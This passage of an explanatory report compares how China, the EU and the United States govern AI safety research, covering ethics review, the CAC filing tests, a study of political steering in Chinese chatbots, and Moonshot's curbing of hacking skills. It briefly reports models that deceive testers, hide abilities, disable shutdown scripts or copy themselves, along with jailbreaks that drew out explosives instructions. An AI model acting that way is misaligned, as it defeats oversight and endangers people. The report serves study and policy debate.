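If the EU excludes the Chinese partner, the two universities can still run their experiments separately. The Swedish half would lose nothing, but only Chinese reviewers would see the Chinese half. The Chinese volunteers, whose own reviewers are least independent of the state, would therefore lose the European check.

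Losing other partners may remove little ethics oversight. Germany might not require any ethics review of the chatbot project, and an American team that only supplied public posts could be exempt. American funding has more influence than American partnership, because federally funded research on people abroad must normally follow the Common Rule or give equivalent protection. A Chinese university that takes part in such a study may have to promise the Office for Human Research Protections that it will comply, but that promise ends when the grant does.

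The EU's decision also directly affects few projects. CEIAS found that China took part in about 107 EU-funded projects across all subjects. MERICS counted almost 37,000 joint European and Chinese AI papers over six years, so most collaboration evidently happens outside the programme. Researchers can continue that work with other funding unless their universities become more cautious.

A second review does not always work either. In 2008 researchers from Tufts University in the United States and several Chinese institutions fed genetically modified "golden rice" to children in Hunan province to test whether it supplied vitamin A. Committees in both countries had approved the study. Chinese officials later found that parents had not been properly told that the rice was genetically modified, and a journal retracted the paper in 2015. The reviews had failed to protect the children, but institutions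 in both countries could investigate afterwards. China dismissed three officials, and Tufts barred its lead researcher from studies on people for two years.

Similarly, Curtin University could investigate the Dalian face study only because one of the authors worked there. A foreign partner may therefore be more useful after something has gone wrong than before, because the partner's institution has its own records and rules, and a reputation to protect.

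Contact between scientists is an even less certain safeguard. Several American scientists knew or suspected that He Jiankui planned to edit human embryos. Some advised him against it, but none raised a public alarm. A Nobel laureate who learned of the pregnancy by email objected, yet remained an adviser to one of He's companies. But more than 120 Chinese scientists publicly condemned the experiment within a day or so of the news. They clearly shared the international objections, though it is unclear how many learned them from foreign colleagues and how many would have reached them anyway.

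Exit controls could make it harder for such colleagues to speak frankly. A Chinese engineer who needs approval for every trip has a reason not to discuss a doubtful government project at a foreign conference. Someone who did could conceivably be accused of endangering national interests abroad, which is a ground for a travel ban.

### When a partnership lends respectability

Critics of joint research reply that foreign partners have sometimes made abusive work look normal. In 2019 The New York Times reported that Li Caixia, the police scientist behind a retracted study of Uyghur faces, had spent 11 months in the Yale University laboratory of the geneticist Kenneth Kidd. Kidd also gave Chinese police scientists DNA samples from other populations, which they compared with samples from Uyghurs. He said he had assumed that the scientists collected their own samples with proper consent. Yale's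 name made the work look more respectable, and apparently nobody in the laboratory checked how the police had obtained Uyghur blood.

For a partner like the police, this argument is stronger than the case for contact. People in Xinjiang can't safely refuse the police a sample, and a foreign ethics committee can't interview them alone to find out whether they agreed freely. A second approval would therefore provide little evidence of consent, even though researchers could cite it in their paper.

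But security rules don't identify such partners very well. Dalian Minzu University isn't one of the Seven Sons, so an exclusion based on military links would not have covered its face study. The same exclusion can end a harmless medical imaging project with a university that also designs missiles.

A university could address the ethical problem directly by setting its own conditions. It could insist on seeing consent records, refuse police partners, and keep the right to withdraw its name if the other side wouldn't answer questions. These conditions are unlikely to satisfy a security official who worries about stolen technology, and they would help only where governments still allow the partnership and the Chinese researchers are free enough to answer.

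## What do the differences mean for AI safety research?

Governments influence AI safety research through money, ethics review and security controls, but they also help decide what counts as unsafe. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent is a safety problem in any country, but China is the only country where a chatbot can fail an official safety test for describing Taiwan as an independent country.

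### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* is awkward to translate because it covers both safety and security. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, uses "safety/security". Official translators have to choose one, and on the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), they translated *anquan* as "safety" in the title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the name of the committee that wrote it.

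TC260 sets technical standards under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Its framework lists many AI risks and remedies. The Chinese text warns of models that deceive their testers, hide their abilities or disable the script meant to shut them down. It also warns of models that produce "illegal information", which in China includes a good deal of political speech. Another listed risk is that unnamed countries use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. American officials defend such controls as a security measure.

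Official AI safety in China therefore covers political content as well as accidents, misuse and loss of control. Foreign readers can easily miss the political part. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, compared the Chinese and English versions of the framework's 2025 edition. The Chinese version warned that illegal content could threaten "ideological security", a phrase missing from the English one.

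### What companies have to test

The framework isn't binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, suggested that the previous edition could preview future technical standards and perhaps regulations.

China's binding tests are narrower. Before a company offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public, it must file the model with the CAC. According to Colville and colleagues, the company must explain how it vetted its training data and submit its test questions and a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. A 2025 TC260 standard lists 31 risks to check for, starting with violations of "core socialist values".

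Sample questions published with the standard suggest what the regulator worries about. They include when human rights can serve as a tool to destabilise a country, and how to promote democratisation in Taiwan through social media. The only question about biological weapons is how to accuse a country of developing them without evidence. None of the questions tests whether the model would help somebody build one. Companies almost certainly run other tests, but whether they can launch a product depends on these.

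An early draft of the standard required models to give acceptable answers to sensitive questions at least 90 percent of the time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #24*. TC260 kept that figure in its February 2024 version, which also required models to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions they should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those they should answer. The 5 percent limit prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all.

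A company with a small safety team will probably work on these tests first. Colville and colleagues found a possible effect of this when they tried simple tricks to get dangerous information out of Qwen2.5, an older Alibaba model. In English, the tricks produced instructions for making explosives, but none worked in Chinese. Alibaba may simply have had more safety data in Chinese, though, and its next model resisted most of the tricks in English too.

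The effect on research funding is harder to measure because Chinese budgets don't separate AI safety from other AI research. TC260's priorities for 2026 give some indication, and include agent safety, model safeguards, personal data and chatbots that imitate people, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. These are mostly problems with products already in use or close to release, and researchers who study them will find it easier to interest a ministry or company than those who study how a future model might escape control.

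### A Swedish-funded study of Chinese models

The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence campaigns, paid for the study by Colville and colleagues at the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media. The researchers are responsible for the conclusions. They wanted to know whether Chinese language models only refuse sensitive questions or also steer what people think, which the Party calls "public opinion guidance".

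The researchers tested models from ten companies, including foreign products built on Chinese models. They asked questions in several languages about subjects such as Xinjiang, Taiwan, religion and China's reputation. They asked each question in a new chat, and asked it three times if they doubted the first answer. They ran most of the models outside the companies' own websites, which add another layer of filtering.

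None of the ten companies' models was completely free of guidance. The answers often depended on the language. Qwen3, Alibaba's model, gave answers in English that aggressively defended Chinese policy in Xinjiang, but its answers in Thai and Hindi cited criticism from Amnesty International. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot that runs on a DeepSeek model, gave a balanced answer in English about Taiwan's history "as its own country". When the researchers mistyped "its" as "it's", the chatbot replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

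The study shows that guidance exists and can survive when a foreign company adapts a model. The researchers did not score a fixed set of answers or ask American models the same political questions, so the study doesn't show how common guidance is. Even slight guidance would also fit the description "not completely free".

One method used to reveal a Qwen model's hidden reasoning is weaker than it looks. The researchers wrote the beginning of the reasoning themselves, including a statement that the model had to remember what its training required it to say about China. The model then listed rules such as staying positive and avoiding criticism. But a language model will readily complete a list that somebody else has started, so these rules may not be the ones Alibaba trained it on.

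Colville and colleagues want the EU to make companies disclose which models their chatbots are built on. They also criticise AI safety researchers for neglecting political manipulation in order to keep Chinese colleagues talking about superintelligence.

### Who does safety research in China

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory is among the most important centres. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. According to Concordia AI, the vice-chairs include a researcher from an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Researchers who study dangerous models therefore write standards with people whose job is public order.

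The laboratory has nevertheless studied dangers that have little to do with public order. In July 2025 it published tests of recent models for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed the laboratory's "red lines", its limits for intolerable risk, but most were good enough at influencing people to cross a lower warning line for persuasion and manipulation.

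Universities have also published alarming results. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two openly available models had copied themselves without human help, Meta's in 50 percent of trials and Alibaba's in 90 percent.

China has no single government AI safety institute like those that Britain and the United States set up in 2023. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It is a network of existing institutions, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's research arm. CAICT runs safety tests that companies can register for, ChinAI reports.

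Companies also do their own research. ByteDance has a new safety department, and DeepSeek has worked on keeping AI agents from cheating at their tasks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing that studies safety and connects Chinese and foreign researchers.

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reported that Chinese researchers published nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models in the six months before May 2024, and that 11 groups wrote a substantial portion of them. The 2025 edition reported that monthly output had more than doubled in a year. Concordia excludes work on content control, so the count doesn't grow just because companies test how their models answer political questions.

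Concordia also runs a public platform that rates the risks of advanced models. Its report on the first quarter of 2026, published in May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stalled. After a new version of the platform went online in July, its risk indices rose severalfold and several models crossed an important threshold.

### Moonshot removes hacking material

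On 23 October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, its most capable model, and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. It also said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking.

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data and practice tasks. In a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the finished model scored 81 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without these precautions. The company's previous model had scored 33 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

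The precautions doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but they undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. A hacker with the new Kimi is still far better equipped than one with the previous version. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can also try to train the missing skills back in.

Still, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) finds Moonshot's account of how it measured and reduced the danger unusually frank for a product launch. Most companies would rather advertise a higher score. Moonshot said it didn't want to release open weights that would be more capable in a cyberattack than any existing model.

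No published rule required Moonshot to curb its new Kimi model's hacking ability. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters report, links the decision to growing fears of AI-powered attacks. Reuters also reported that, a week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restricting tools that find software flaws automatically. Moonshot may have wanted to act before regulators required it to. Concordia AI interprets the proposed controls as still allowing the publication of open weights.

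### American companies and the federal testing centre

In the United States, companies do most of the safety testing of advanced models and decide most of what the public learns about it. They usually publish a safety report with a major release, and some let outside groups test a model before releasing it.

The federal government has an AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The centre was set up to test models by agreement with their developers, with no power to stop a release.

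CAISI has also tested Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. That finding is consistent with the Swedish-funded study, which did not include a direct comparison with American models.

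So official American testing covers some political content too. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "ideologically neutral". But that order applies only to government purchases, and an American company can sell the public a chatbot with any political slant.

Illinois, California and New York have passed laws that require leading developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks, according to *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026). California requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their risk assessment by the day they release a new model.

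### The EU's code for the largest models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which only very large models need. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026.

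A code of practice from July 2025 describes how to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, while Meta refused. Developers who follow it must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They assess these risks before release and send the Commission a report, normally with results from independent evaluators.

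The fourth risk includes changing the beliefs of large numbers of people through persuasion or deception. A European developer of a very large model therefore has to investigate roughly the same question as the chatbot laboratory. Chinese developers have the same duties if they supply such a model in the EU, even if its weights are open.

| | What must a developer do before release? | Who checks? |
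|---|---|---|
| China | Test answers, including political ones, and file the model before offering it to the public | The CAC, which can refuse the filing |
| United States | No general federal duty; California requires the largest developers to publish a risk summary | State authorities, usually afterwards |
| EU | Assess and reduce the systemic risks of the largest models | The Commission, which doesn't approve models in advance |

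Of the three, only China normally requires an official to accept a public chatbot before launch. The EU has the most explicit duty to look for catastrophic risks.

### Does state direction make AI safer sooner?

*Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) compares AI regulation in four jurisdictions and concludes that China's central directives allow fast implementation but limit transparency and outside oversight. People who argue about Chinese AI safety tend to emphasise either the speed or the limits on scrutiny.

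China regulated generative AI quickly. Its rules took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT, and applied to every company offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and its first duties for general-purpose models took effect more than four years later.

But China has used this speed mainly to control content. Its revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI without adding legal requirements, and its guidelines on AI emergencies only briefly mention the risks of the most advanced models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. A major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger was unlikely in the near term. The same organisation found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks (Concordia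 AI's *AI Safety in China #24*).

The case for state direction therefore rests mostly on what China could do. If the CAC added hacking and biological weapons to its filing tests, every company with a public chatbot would have to take them seriously within months. No American official could impose such a test on the whole country that quickly. So far, the strongest precaution of this kind in China is probably Moonshot's, which the company itself decided to take.

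Colville and colleagues doubt that Beijing is serious about catastrophic risk. They think the 2025 framework probably used the phrase to impress foreigners. That is harder to believe of the 2026 edition, because its Chinese text has one box on models that resist shutdown or break out of a test environment into real systems, and another on autonomous cyberattacks. But the same text makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority", and the government has generally acted accordingly.

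The opposite argument is that a powerful state hides failures and keeps researchers away from awkward questions. Chinese companies don't publish the safety assessments, keyword lists or test questions they give the CAC. CAICT's benchmark covered whether models seek power or are hostile to humanity, but ChinAI noticed that a May 2025 update reported only hallucinations, which are facts a model invents. CAICT may have suppressed the other results or found them unreliable.

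Chinese researchers publish unfavorable findings about technical dangers. The Fudan team reported AI self-replication, Concordia publishes rising risk scores, and Moonshot disclosed how good its model would otherwise have been at hacking. American companies are selective about what they disclose too, and OpenAI's safety researchers say the company's dismissals in 2026 made colleagues afraid to speak.

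The objection is much stronger for political subjects. It is hard to imagine a Chinese university publishing a study of how well Chinese chatbots spread the Party's views on Xinjiang. Many of the answers that Colville and colleagues criticise are safe by the CAC's standards. A Chinese researcher can study manipulation by criminals, companies or foreign governments, but probably not manipulation by the Chinese government, which sets the tests.

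### When ethics review slows a safety test

Ethics rules can delay research meant to make AI safer. In China, a study of persuasive chatbots may need expert re-examination. The rules, as translated by Geopolitechs, contain no faster review process for a team that builds such a system only to measure how dangerous it is.

The delay matters because the public may have moved on to a newer model by the time a team gets approval. A company that has filed its chatbot with the CAC may also be able to skip the expert panel, so an independent university team checking the company's claims could face a slower procedure than the company does.

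It isn't clear how often this happens. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published its persuasion results in 2025, when the high-risk list already applied, but it is not publicly known whether an expert panel reviewed the work. Researchers can also avoid some delays by having a chatbot argue with another program that plays the voter. Such a test harms nobody, but it may be a poor guide to how real people respond.

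A Swiss case shows why persuasion studies need some review. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments arguing with people on a Reddit forum. Some accounts pretended to be trauma counsellors or victims of sexual assault. A university ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible, but its advice wasn't binding. After the forum's moderators protested in April 2025, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

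Researchers can run large persuasion studies with willing participants. In December 2025, researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute and several universities published experiments in which almost 77,000 people discussed politics with chatbots. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This finding is useful to anyone who wants to limit manipulation, but the details of the methods would also help propagandists.

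A sensible compromise would be to approve a test procedure once and let the team use it on several models, as long as the volunteers and the risks to them stayed similar. The team would still have to report any model that was far more persuasive than expected.

### Talks, hotlines and the Paris Call

Researchers can make up for some gaps in another country's testing by examining its models themselves, which is fairly easy when the weights are open. The newsletter AI Under Heaven reports that Britain's AI Security Institute got past DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards by asking again. Zhou Bowen wants to go further and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. China does not currently belong to the international network of safety institutes that the United States and the EU helped to found in 2024.

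Chinese and Western scientists work on some of the same documents. China and the EU both nominated members of the expert panel for the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, 2026). But meeting in person may become harder if more Chinese AI researchers need permission to travel.

The governments of China and the United States began talking about AI more regularly in 2026. According to Fudan University (2026), the meeting during President Trump's visit to China in May gave AI a more practical place in the two countries' strategic dialogue. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September.

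When President Xi came to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with its next meeting due by November. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, points out that neither side agreed to slow anything down. Xi said AI must stay under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

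An incident channel could be valuable if a model from one country attacked computers in the other. It would help researchers less, because they need test methods and results, much of which governments are likely to keep secret.

Both governments also suspect that safety proposals are a way to hold them back. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowing of the most advanced AI and described a race between democracies and authoritarian states. China's foreign ministry dismissed it as fearmongering. Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal say when countries set the standards. China has promoted its own forum, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization.

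On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

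China did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did the United States, Google or Meta. China did sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 and the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025, which the United States rejected, so its absence doesn't show a general refusal to join such statements. But European companies can download Kimi or DeepSeek and build products on them, and the Chinese developers have not promised under the Paris Call to warn anybody in Europe when something goes wrong.
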